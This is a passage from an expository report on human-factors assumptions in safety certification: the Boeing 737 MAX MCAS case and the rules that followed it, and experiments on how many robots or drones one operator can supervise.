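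A regulator who had asked these eight pilots which display to approve could therefore have rejected the one that worked best. Pilots' opinions are still useful, because pilots can spot a confusing label or an instruction that makes no sense in flight, and may do so faster than any experiment. But if a manufacturer claims that crews will respond correctly to several failures at once, the regulator should ask for measurements of how crews respond in that situation.

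Singer and Dekker's experiment used only eight pilots, with enough approaches for each to meet every cascade on every display. That design keeps differences in skill from distorting the comparison, but pilots may recognise a cascade the second time they see it, so the order of the displays matters. The experiment also used a part-task simulator, which reproduces only part of a pilot's work. This is a reasonable way to rank displays, but the response times are a poor estimate of how long a crew would take in a real cockpit.

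Four prepared cascades also cannot show what happens when the guidance is wrong. The maritime students described earlier took more incorrect actions when their support tool simply gave them the answer, and a pilot used to good advice may also stop checking it. Checking the advice was a large part of the crew's work on flight 32, and they had time to do it.

Singer and Dekker warned against concluding that designers should simply automate more. The Qantas crew's decision about the fuel illustrates why. A "do and show" display might have transferred fuel through the damaged system before anyone had seen the leak.

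## The Boeing 737 MAX and the rules that followed

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a false sensor reading, and Boeing's safety assessment assumed that the pilots would recognise this and stop it. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators have since found how this assumption entered the assessment, how Boeing tested it and what the crews did instead.

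### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During design, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing first intended MCAS for a middle range of speeds and later extended it to lower ones.

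According to the NTSB, the original MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and once the reading fell, it moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

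With a working sensor, MCAS would stop by itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. If the sensor wrongly read high, it would keep doing so, and MCAS would start again after each correction. To stop it permanently, the pilots had to move two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the electric trim motor. They then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

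### How an assumption about pilots set the hazard class

Boeing's hazard assessment considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could when it should not have moved it at all. For normal flight, Boeing classified this as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The assessment used four assumptions about pilots:

- They readily recognise an uncommanded input and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
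- They do not need exceptional skill or strength to counter it.
- They act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- They follow the memorised procedures they have trained on.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. They were also consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The third comes almost word for word from an FAA flight-test guide. The guide assumes that the pilot will act immediately and concludes that the extra forces will therefore not last for any significant time.

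The "major" grade allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor at a time. The FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but it does accept one in which a single failure can cause a major condition. The grade depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly.

The classification also implied that pilots had to be extremely reliable. Let λ be the number of times MCAS wrongly activates per flight hour, and let *q* be the chance that the crew respond badly enough to crash. Then

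$$\text{crashes per flight hour} = \lambda q$$

The FAA allows a major failure once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one once in a billion. If MCAS failed as often as the first limit allows, crews could crash after at most one in 10,000 of those failures and still meet the second. British inspectors do not let a chemical plant claim that an operator responding to an ordinary alarm fails less often than one time in ten. If pilots failed that often, MCAS failures would cause a crash about once in a million flight hours, a thousand times the catastrophic limit.

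Airline pilots with a memorised procedure may well fail much less often than one time in ten, and false sensor readings may occur less often than the limit for a major failure allows. But Boeing did not have to show that crews were good enough to make up the difference, because the FAA does not ask manufacturers to quantify crew error.

### The simulator test

Boeing tested how pilots responded by moving the stabiliser in an engineering flight simulator at the rate and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. In 2016, after Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds, pilots repeated the evaluation in a simulator with motion, and Boeing kept the same classification.

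Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to examine how pilots responded to MCAS whatever the underlying cause, so it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct the airspeed and altitude readings, so a false reading would have made the captain's instruments disagree with the first officer's. It would also have set off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

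| What the pilot notices | In Boeing's test | With a false sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, heavier column, nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Engineers can reasonably ignore the cause when they calculate what happens to the aircraft, because the stabiliser has the same effect whatever moved it. But pilots also have to work out what is wrong, and the cause determines what else they see and hear while they do. The test measured how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser alone, but Boeing applied the result to a failure in which the moving stabiliser was one of several problems.

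The order of events also differed. In the simulator, the moving stabiliser was the first problem, but on all three flights with the fault, the stick shaker started around take-off, before the crew had retracted the flaps and MCAS could act. The crews were therefore already dealing with a stall warning and conflicting instruments when the stabiliser began to move. In Jipp's experiment, people reacted more slowly to a second failure than to the first, which is a reason to expect that the order would matter.

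Boeing also concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure. But MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped, and began again five seconds after the pilot had corrected the trim. A pilot who expected a runaway to be continuous could reasonably have doubted that this was one. The stall warning may have added to the confusion, since lowering the nose is the right response to a stall.

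Boeing had at least one warning that pilots might respond too slowly. In 2020, a House of Representatives committee that investigated the MAX reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS input in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. One pilot's result cannot establish how often crews would fail, but it was a reason to test more pilots before classifying the failure as "major".

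### What the three crews did

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the accident, with a different crew, so the assumption can be compared with how three crews responded. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on both Lion Air flights, and the difference was 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight.

| Flight | Nose-down inputs from MCAS | Cut-out switches | Outcome |
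|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Several before the crew noticed the pattern | Used, reversed, then used again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | More than 20 in six minutes | Not used | Crashed, 189 killed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Two before the crew used the switches, and one just before the crash | Used, then apparently reversed | Crashed, 157 killed |

The first crew countered several inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and turned it off again. The crew went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser, and flew the rest of the way with manual trim. They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. After landing, the captain told an engineer about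 the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for another system. According to the Indonesian investigators, the aircraft's log did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser procedure, so the next crew did not know how the first crew had handled the problem.

On flight 610, the crew countered the first two MCAS inputs with the trim switches. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from acting, but it began again when they retracted them. On average, it moved the stabiliser at least once every 18 seconds. The crew corrected each input until the last few, which they did not fully counter. Meanwhile, the first officer was asking air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed.

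The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued a directive that described repeated nose-down inputs after a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the switches in the cut-out position. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and moved them to cut-out after the second input, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data show two brief uses of the electric trim about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. Five seconds after the second use, MCAS acted again and the nose began to drop.

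None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely needed several inputs to recognise the problem, and they turned the motor back on once before leaving it off.

Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they make a rate of one failure in 10,000 very hard to believe. If crews failed independently at that rate, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would be about three in 100 million. Two crashes would fit that rate only if about 20,000 other crews had handled the same fault successfully, and nobody has suggested that anywhere near that many did.

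### Design, training and the crews

Accident investigators agreed that MCAS had pushed both aircraft down, but they disagreed about how much weight to give the crews' actions. The NTSB said that its 2019 report, which used preliminary accident information, left the analysis of those actions to the countries leading the investigations. But Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, did say that Boeing and the FAA had expected pilots to respond differently from how these crews did when several alarms sounded together, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

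Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors without naming a main cause. They included the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor reporting of problems on the aircraft's previous flight. The investigators also criticised how the crew flew by hand, carried out checklists and communicated, and noted that similar weaknesses had appeared in their training.

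The investigators repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 more, addressed to seven organisations that included the airline, Boeing and both countries' regulators, according to Sumwalt's (2019) testimony to the US Senate, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*.

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, put much more weight on the design. It named the repeated MCAS inputs as the most probable cause and criticised what Boeing had told and taught pilots about the system. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but said in its comments that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures they had been given. It wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of engine thrust, and it blamed the airline for not preparing them properly. The French BEA also thought the Ethiopian report included too little about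 the crew's performance.

The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians attributed the failure to an electrical fault that originated in production, while the NTSB attributed it to a collision with an object, probably a bird. The cause affects who was responsible for the false reading, but MCAS would have acted on that reading in either case.

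One can accept the NTSB's criticism of the crew and still reject Boeing's assumption. An accident investigator may reasonably ask whether this crew could have saved the aircraft, and the earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could. But a manufacturer classifying a hazard has to ask how many of the world's crews would save it, including tired or less well-trained ones. If recovery required better trim technique, thrust control and preparation than a real airline crew had, that counts against the "major" classification, even if the crew made mistakes.

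The Ethiopian crew had a directive written specifically for this failure. If they failed because the airline had not trained them well on it, Boeing's original assumption that pilots needed no specific procedure looks even weaker. Better training might have saved the aircraft, but the assumption would then hold only for airlines that provided that training.

### Existing rules on multiple alerts

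The FAA's regulations already covered situations in which several alerts occur at once. Section 25.1322 requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify a problem and decide what to do. The alerts must be easy to detect and understand under all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". When the FAA proposed updating this rule in 2009, it explained that alerts exist to get the crew's attention and inform them of specific conditions.

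Section 25.1309, the general rule on system safety, required manufacturers to warn crews of unsafe conditions in time for corrective action, and to design controls and warnings to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. The version that applied when Boeing assessed the MAX also required the safety analysis to consider the warning cues and the action the crew needed to take.

These rules set sensible goals, but the system-safety guidance on meeting them allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly if the warnings had been designed to minimise error. The alerting guidance said that the correct action would normally be in a checklist and either part of training or "basic airmanship". A manufacturer could therefore rely on the alerts to produce the right response, and on the pilots' training to make the alerts sufficient, without testing the two together.

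The FAA excused the MAX from parts of the current alerting rule because it was an update of an older aircraft, The Seattle Times reported in 2019. The 737 also lacked the kind of central alerting display found on most newer airliners, which lists failures by urgency.

The FAA had known for years that it lacked a good way to check assumptions about pilots. In 2002 a team with representatives from the agency, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions studied how the FAA certified airliners. The team found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and considered the existing qualitative methods not "very satisfactory". It called for better ways to determine and validate how people respond to failures, and noted that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents. The team was especially concerned about wrong responses after a malfunction,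 which is what happened on the MAX sixteen years later.

The NTSB thought researchers had probably developed more rigorous methods since 2002, but it was concerned that manufacturers did not commonly use them and the FAA did not require them. Singer and Dekker had already shown in 2000 that it was possible to compare crews' responses to multiple failures in a simulator.

### The seven recommendations

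In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations and asked for a reply within 90 days. According to the NTSB, Congress later directed the FAA to carry out recommendations from the MAX investigations, citing them by number. The table compares each of the seven with later changes to designs and rules.

| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked for | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
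| A-19-10 | Make Boeing consider all possible alerts in its MAX safety assessments, and change designs, procedures or training where needed | Boeing redesigned MCAS, and the FAA reviewed the aircraft before letting it fly again in November 2020 |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners | The FAA's 2024 system-safety rule covers new applications but does not reopen assessments of aircraft already certified |
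| A-19-12 | Notify foreign regulators of A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it | This asked only for a notice, so it did not require a change to any rule |
| A-19-13 | Develop robust tools and methods for validating assumptions about pilots | The FAA's 2024 circular still leaves the assessment of crew response to judgement |
| A-19-14 | Put those methods into rules and guidance, and re-examine existing assumptions | The circular asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise and respond to failures, but sets no standard test |
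| A-19-15 | Develop standards for tools that help pilots understand and prioritise failures | A 2020 law lists general functions that alerting systems must have |
| A-19-16 | Require these tools on airliners | The law applies to new designs, with an exception for older applications |

The changes to the MAX itself went furthest. The new MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The aircraft therefore depends much less on pilots diagnosing a fault quickly. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again, and regulators from four jurisdictions had airline crews with different levels of experience try the proposed training.

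The recommendation for better methods, A-19-13, matters most for future aircraft because several of the others depend on it. A manufacturer can list all the alerts a failure produces and still misjudge how a crew will react to them. Without an agreed way to test those reactions, the FAA has little basis for rejecting a manufacturer's confident prediction.

### New rules after the crashes

Most of the American reforms either require particular equipment or mainly make manufacturers write down their assumptions about pilots, rather than test whether those assumptions are true.

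The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. Starting two years later, it barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner design unless the crew-alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions. This provision does not require the manufacturer to measure whether such a system improves crews' responses, although Singer and Dekker's results give some reason to expect that it would.

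Boeing had not finished certifying two new versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by the deadline. In December 2022 Congress exempted applications filed before the 2020 law took effect, so both versions could keep the older alerting system. In return, Congress required MAX aircraft to have an additional way to check the angle of attack and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built aircraft have to comply one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and those already in service three years after.

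Boeing argued that pilots who fly several versions of the MAX would be safer with the same cockpit in all of them. The concern is fair, because a pilot who switches between two alerting systems might use the wrong habits in an emergency. But the older system had already left two crews without help prioritising several simultaneous alerts. The best way to compare these risks would be to test crews on the same failures in both cockpits, including crews who regularly switch between them.

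In 2022 the FAA proposed a system safety rule that it said would make the requirements for safety assessments more comprehensive and consistent. It finalized the rule in August 2024. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Overhaul Of Airliner Certification* presented the proposal as the agency's response to the MAX, but noted that it focused mainly on latent failures, which neither crews nor mechanics can see and which can become dangerous when combined with another failure.

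That rule deals with a real danger, but the MAX crews' main difficulty was telling what several alerts meant and which one to deal with first. These alerts made the false sensor reading visible from take-off.

The advisory circular that accompanies the rule comes closer to that problem, because it calls for the manufacturer to verify the crew's response. This goes beyond documentation, but it does not require a trial with ordinary airline crews, and the manufacturer can support its case with engineering judgement. The manufacturer may also assume that the indicating system is otherwise working, whereas on the MAX the failed sensor supplied information to the instruments and the stall warning. A similar fault could still cause trouble if the manufacturer examined the response to each indication separately.

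Another proposal, the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), would implement part of the 2020 law by requiring manufacturers to submit safety-critical information about new and modified airliners and keep it up to date. The law's definition covers systems such as MCAS that can move important controls without a command from the pilots. The disclosures might help the FAA notice a system whose power has grown during development, as MCAS's did, but would not necessarily lead it to question the assumptions about pilots. Boeing's assumptions came largely from the agency's own guidance, so officials who read them would have had little reason to object.

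### European practice

European rules for airliners closely resemble American ones because regulators on both sides try to keep them aligned. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted a general rule on how cockpit equipment should help crews avoid and manage errors, CS 25.1302, before the American regulator did. The rule requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and, as far as practicable, to help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

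The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2011) proposed an equivalent American rule. The rule took effect in 2013, after Boeing had applied to certify the MAX.

Under EASA's guidance, a manufacturer can show that a cockpit meets this rule in several ways, including analysis, comparison with an earlier design, and evaluations or tests with pilots. EASA expects more scrutiny of features that are new, complex or closely connected with other systems. Of the general rules described here, this rule comes closest to requiring validation, but the manufacturer and EASA still have to agree which features need tests. MCAS could have looked like a minor extension of an existing trim system, and that would have been a reason to test it less.

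After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that EASA consider a dedicated warning to help crews understand a failure that sets off several messages. According to the NTSB, the recommendation was closed in February 2019 with EASA's response rated "partially adequate".

When EASA allowed the MAX to fly again in January 2021, it permitted crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a marked circuit breaker, so that the noise and vibration would not distract them while they dealt with other problems. Canada's regulator did the same, but the FAA did not include this step in its procedures. EASA also pressed Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack information, which Congress later required.

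A crew who silence a stall warning because they wrongly think it is false would lose the signal that could save them in a real stall. European and American regulators therefore made different judgements about which mistake pilots were more likely to make. A simulator trial with both false and genuine stall warnings could test this.

### Proposals in 2026

Congress has returned to the problem of simultaneous alerts because of the January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners suppress some warnings close to the ground, and the NTSB recommended reconsidering the altitudes at which they do so.

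The House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or ALERT Act, would give the FAA 180 days to evaluate the benefits and hazards of lowering those altitudes. The FAA would have to consider "false, misleading, or potentially overlapping alerts", as well as training, human factors and the NTSB's simulations. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a differently worded version, which mentions "overlapping, conflicting, and simultaneous alerts".

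Both versions list this among the things to consider. The FAA could meet the requirement with a written discussion, and no manufacturer would have to test a crew. The clause also applies only to one collision-avoidance system, so it would not have affected MCAS. It could still be useful, because an earlier warning on a landing approach may help prevent a collision but may also interrupt an already busy crew.

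Another part of the House legislation covered equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB criticised it for requiring the FAA's rulemaking committee to consider many issues that could prevent the equipment from being adopted. The NTSB wanted Congress to cite the recommendation by number and tell the FAA to carry it out, as Congress had done after the MAX investigations.

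According to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026), the House passed the ALERT Act in April. The Senate had passed its own bill in December 2025, but it failed in the House. The NTSB complained that Congress then left for its August recess without agreeing on a final version.

In June 2026 the FAA separately proposed to modernise its certification standards for airliners and their engines, mainly to speed up certification and bring American rules closer to European ones (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). It expects to grant fewer exemptions and special conditions while maintaining or improving safety.

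AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists cabin interiors, emergency exits, oxygen outlets, and engine and propeller controls among the proposal's topics, but not assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. The proposal does address some NTSB recommendations. One change would require a means of stopping pilots from moving the power levers of propeller aircraft into an unsafe range in flight, unless the aircraft is certified for it. With a physical barrier, the manufacturer would not have to assume that a busy pilot will never make that mistake, and would have less human behaviour to validate.

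The FAA extended the comment period for this proposal to 24 September 2026, and its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026) listed no final version in mid-September.

AVweb's *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* reports that, under a draft FAA circular, manufacturers should demonstrate acceptable workload, error rates and task times for touchscreens. For voice controls, the FAA considers the share of commands carried out successfully a more useful measure than the share of words recognised. It gives the example of a system that recognises 93% of words but carries out only 65% of commands.

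Those two figures are compatible. If a system recognises each word of a six-word command 93% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole command right about 65% of the time. The same calculation can apply to pilots responding to a failure. If they have to notice an alert, interpret it, choose a checklist and carry out three steps, and they have an independent 93% chance of doing each correctly, they will also complete the whole response about 65% of the time. The draft covers cockpit controls rather than responses to failures, but its emphasis on measuring the complete task would have been useful in Boeing's simulator test.

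## Trials of one operator supervising many drones or robots

The pilots in these accidents faced many alerts from one aircraft, but someone who supervises a fleet of drones or robots may get requests for help from many machines at once. Fan-out, the number of vehicles or robots one person can supervise effectively, is usually estimated from average workload, like the staffing of the 100-vehicle fleet described earlier.

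### Estimating fan-out

The estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working alone again. While one vehicle works through its neglect time, the operator can help others, one after another. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and counting the first vehicle adds one:

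$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

If a vehicle works alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise 11 vehicles.

This works perfectly only if the vehicles need help one at a time. The operator is then busy every minute, and no vehicle waits. If all 11 need help at once, the first gets it immediately, the second waits one minute and the last waits ten, for an average wait of five minutes.

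Even without a common-cause event, requests sometimes bunch together by chance. In the table, the two times still average ten minutes and one minute, but both vary randomly, as in a standard queueing model with exponential distributions.

| Vehicles | Average wait for help | Average number working unattended | Average wait for the last vehicle if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 seconds | 5.2 | 5 minutes |
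| 11 | 2.1 minutes | 8.4 | 10 minutes |
| 16 | 5.4 minutes | 9.8 | 15 minutes |

Increasing the fleet from 11 vehicles to 16 adds only 1.4 working vehicles and more than doubles the average wait. A company that judges an operator by the fleet's total output could therefore keep adding vehicles long after the waits have become dangerous.

The danger of waiting depends on the vehicle. A warehouse robot can usually stand still, but a drone in the air drains its battery. Suppose each vehicle can wait safely for three minutes. If all 11 need help at once, the operator can start helping the first four in time, and the other seven will wait too long. The number the operator can reach in time is the safe waiting time divided by the interaction time, plus one. This is the fan-out formula with a different time in the numerator, and in a common-cause event the safe waiting time matters more than the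 time it replaces.

### Adding the time to catch up

The basic formula leaves out the time an operator needs to choose a vehicle and work out what it was doing. If this takes 30 seconds, each vehicle occupies the operator for a minute and a half, and fan-out drops from 11 to seven. If 11 vehicles need attention at once, the last waits 15 minutes instead of ten.

Later models include this time and the time vehicles spend waiting. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a model with four parts: what happens to a robot while the operator is helping it, what happens to it while nobody is, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot to help, and which robot the operator chooses. The whole mission is simulated from these parts, so queues form much as they would in practice.

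No model gives a single value for fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise, that applies everywhere. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that fan-out varies widely with the task, how people control the robots and how the robots behave. An estimate from one company's delivery drones may therefore be no use for another's.

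### Telling operators where to look

Crandall and colleagues first measured how many robots people could manage in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Sixteen participants each supervised teams of two, four, six and eight robots. They had eight minutes to find 22 objects in a maze-like building and bring them out. They earned a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for searching a video image.

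Participants scored highest with four to six robots. With eight, they lost more robots without collecting more objects. They could have left two robots outside and done as well as with six, but only three people used fewer robots than they had. Most sent in too many, then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

That last minute is the closest this experiment came to a common-cause event, because the same deadline applied to every robot in the building. Participants knew exactly when the deadline would come, but most did not prepare for it. This is a reason to doubt that operators will leave enough spare time for a burst of requests they cannot predict.

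The researchers then used their model to work out which robots an operator should help first in each minute of the mission. With 24 possible orders of priority in each of eight minutes, there were about 110 billion plans, so they used a search algorithm to find a good one. In the last three minutes, this plan gave low priority to sending robots into the building. The model predicted that operators who followed the plan with eight robots would score nearly three points more.

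Twelve new participants each supervised eight robots in three ways: choosing robots themselves, choosing with the computer's suggestions highlighted, and pressing a button to let the computer choose. Scores were lowest when the computer chose, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant (p = 0.609).

The plan failed partly because the model assumed that interaction times would stay the same when the computer chose the robot. Participants instead took about 1.6 seconds longer over each interaction than people in the first experiment. They had not picked the robot themselves, so they sometimes needed more time to understand its situation.

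A computer upgrade between the experiments had also made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. The model's predictions matched the results only after the researchers corrected it for both changes. A company that uses such a model to set staffing would need to recheck it after even a small interface change.

Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide operators' attention without dictating it. Eight of the 12 participants liked the suggestions best, and eight liked the computer's choices least, although they found the work less demanding when the computer chose. Some said the suggestions drew their attention to robots they might have missed.

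These preferences support guidance more than the performance results do, since suggestions did not significantly improve scores either. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and the statistical test treated the 36 missions as if 36 different people had carried them out, which made a real difference harder to detect. A stronger reason to let operators overrule the computer is that the model was wrong twice in one experiment, and people who have to obey it cannot compensate for its errors.

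### Choosing who should help

A centre with several operators also has to decide who should deal with each problem. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested software that makes this decision with 20 people working in pairs. A nursing robot collected medicines from shelves, and the researchers simulated failures such as a missed grasp or an object too large to pick up. In each pair, one participant stood near the robot wearing an augmented-reality headset, while the other worked remotely from a screen. Both solved small Sudoku puzzles until the robot requested help from one of them.

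The software estimated each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness from how they had handled earlier failures. To assign each new failure, it weighed these estimates against the failure's demands, its urgency and the share of the repair work each person had already done. The researchers compared this method with assigning failures at random.

| | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
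| Mean duration of failures | 312.7 seconds | 257.6 seconds |
| Time to complete the task | 633 seconds | 572 seconds |
| Failures resolved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Remote operator's failures resolved within the limit | 40.5% | 55% |

The durations in the first row appear to be totals for a whole trial, because a single failure could hardly have lasted half a trial. If so, the robot spent 49% of its time waiting for help under random allocation and 45% under adaptive allocation. Participants solved Sudoku puzzles at about the same rate under both.

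Most of the gain probably came from giving more work to the local operator, who was faster. If the two operators' repair times add up to the total, the remote operator's time fell from about 222 seconds to 146, while the local operator's rose from about 90 to 112. A simple rule that sent most failures to the local operator might have done as well, but the researchers compared their software only with random allocation.

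There was only one robot, so the pair never had two failed robots at once. The published formula includes how much time each person has already spent on repairs, but not how many failures are waiting for them. If ten robots failed in the same way in the same minute, it could send all ten to the same person. Genua and colleagues plan to test larger teams of operators, but testing more robots would reveal more about this problem.

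Even with adaptive allocation, remote operators missed the time limit for 45% of the failures assigned to them, although they handled one failure at a time and their only other task was an easy puzzle. This result is discouraging for designs in which one remote operator supervises many robots.

### Changing swarms and simultaneous hazards

The number of drones in a swarm can change during a mission as some fail and others join. Hunt and colleagues studied the effect on 34 people in two online experiments. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. Swarm size changed between clips, by two drones at a time in one experiment and by up to 16 in the other.

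Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. Participants tended to rate the same number of drones as easier if the previous clip had shown slightly fewer, and harder if it had shown slightly more. When the number changed by eight or more, this difference in workload ratings faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

The researchers attribute the first result to workload that lingers after a harder task, and the second to a shock that resets it. A simpler explanation for the first is that people gave ratings close to their previous ones. The second does not fit the researchers' prediction that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level. The accuracy result matters more for safety because it suggests that people notice less just after a swarm suddenly grows.

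Hunt and colleagues say that their task was not meant to model real drone failures, which software could often detect. They expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, and the experiment tested neither.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested several problems at once, but with only one vehicle to supervise. Eighteen participants monitored either a simulated car or drone through four camera views while up to three other vehicles approached it almost simultaneously. These vehicles could start from eight positions on one level around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

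Participants watched camera feeds, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard, or had both. They reported higher workload and lower awareness for the drone. Average awareness scores for the drone were 16.0 with cameras alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without the cameras. The vest did not significantly change workload.

Operators may still need cameras despite these results. The vest gave the direction of each hazard directly, while people with only the cameras had to search four views for it. Arrows on the screen might have helped just as much. The scores also measured how aware people felt, and the analysis did not cover whether they located the hazards correctly.

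In pilot tests of the vest, a vibration that swept across the body worked well for one hazard but confused people when there were several, so the researchers replaced it with a short pulse at one point. If they had tested only one hazard at a time, they might have kept the sweeping vibration, which failed with three hazards.

| Experiment | What each person supervised | Problems at the same time |
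|---|---|---|
| Crandall and colleagues | Two to eight robots | Routine requests that could overlap, but no added failures |
| Genua and colleagues | One robot, shared with a partner | One failure at a time |
| Hunt and colleagues | A swarm of 4 to 24 drones | One missing drone in each clip |
| Wang and colleagues | One car or drone | Up to three hazards, which people only had to report, with no time limit |

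None of these experiments had several vehicles fail together while one person tried to rescue them all in time. A company could use the results to improve an interface or plan for a normal day, but they are not evidence that one operator could handle several vehicles failing from a common cause.

### How regulators approve one-to-many flights

Under Part 107, the current US rule for small drones, one person may not pilot more than one drone at a time without a waiver from the FAA. In August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, which sets rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, where nobody on the ground has to keep the drone in view. The proposal would cover uses such as package delivery, farming and surveying, with drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025).

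Part 108 is not yet final. The law gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it, but on 3 December it was still under White House review, as it had been since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The proposal had drawn more than a million comments. In January 2026 the FAA asked for more comments on how aircraft make their positions known electronically and which aircraft should give way, but not on how many drones one person may supervise.

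Under the proposal, a company could get a permit fairly quickly for lower-risk flights. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* explains that the company would need a certificate if the size, weight, speed or number of its drones made the operation riskier. Before issuing a certificate, the FAA would review the operation thoroughly, and the company would need a training programme and a formal safety management system.

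Certified companies would also need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and a flight coordinator. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drones directly. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, notes that the proposal, unlike Part 107, does not require a pilot's certificate.

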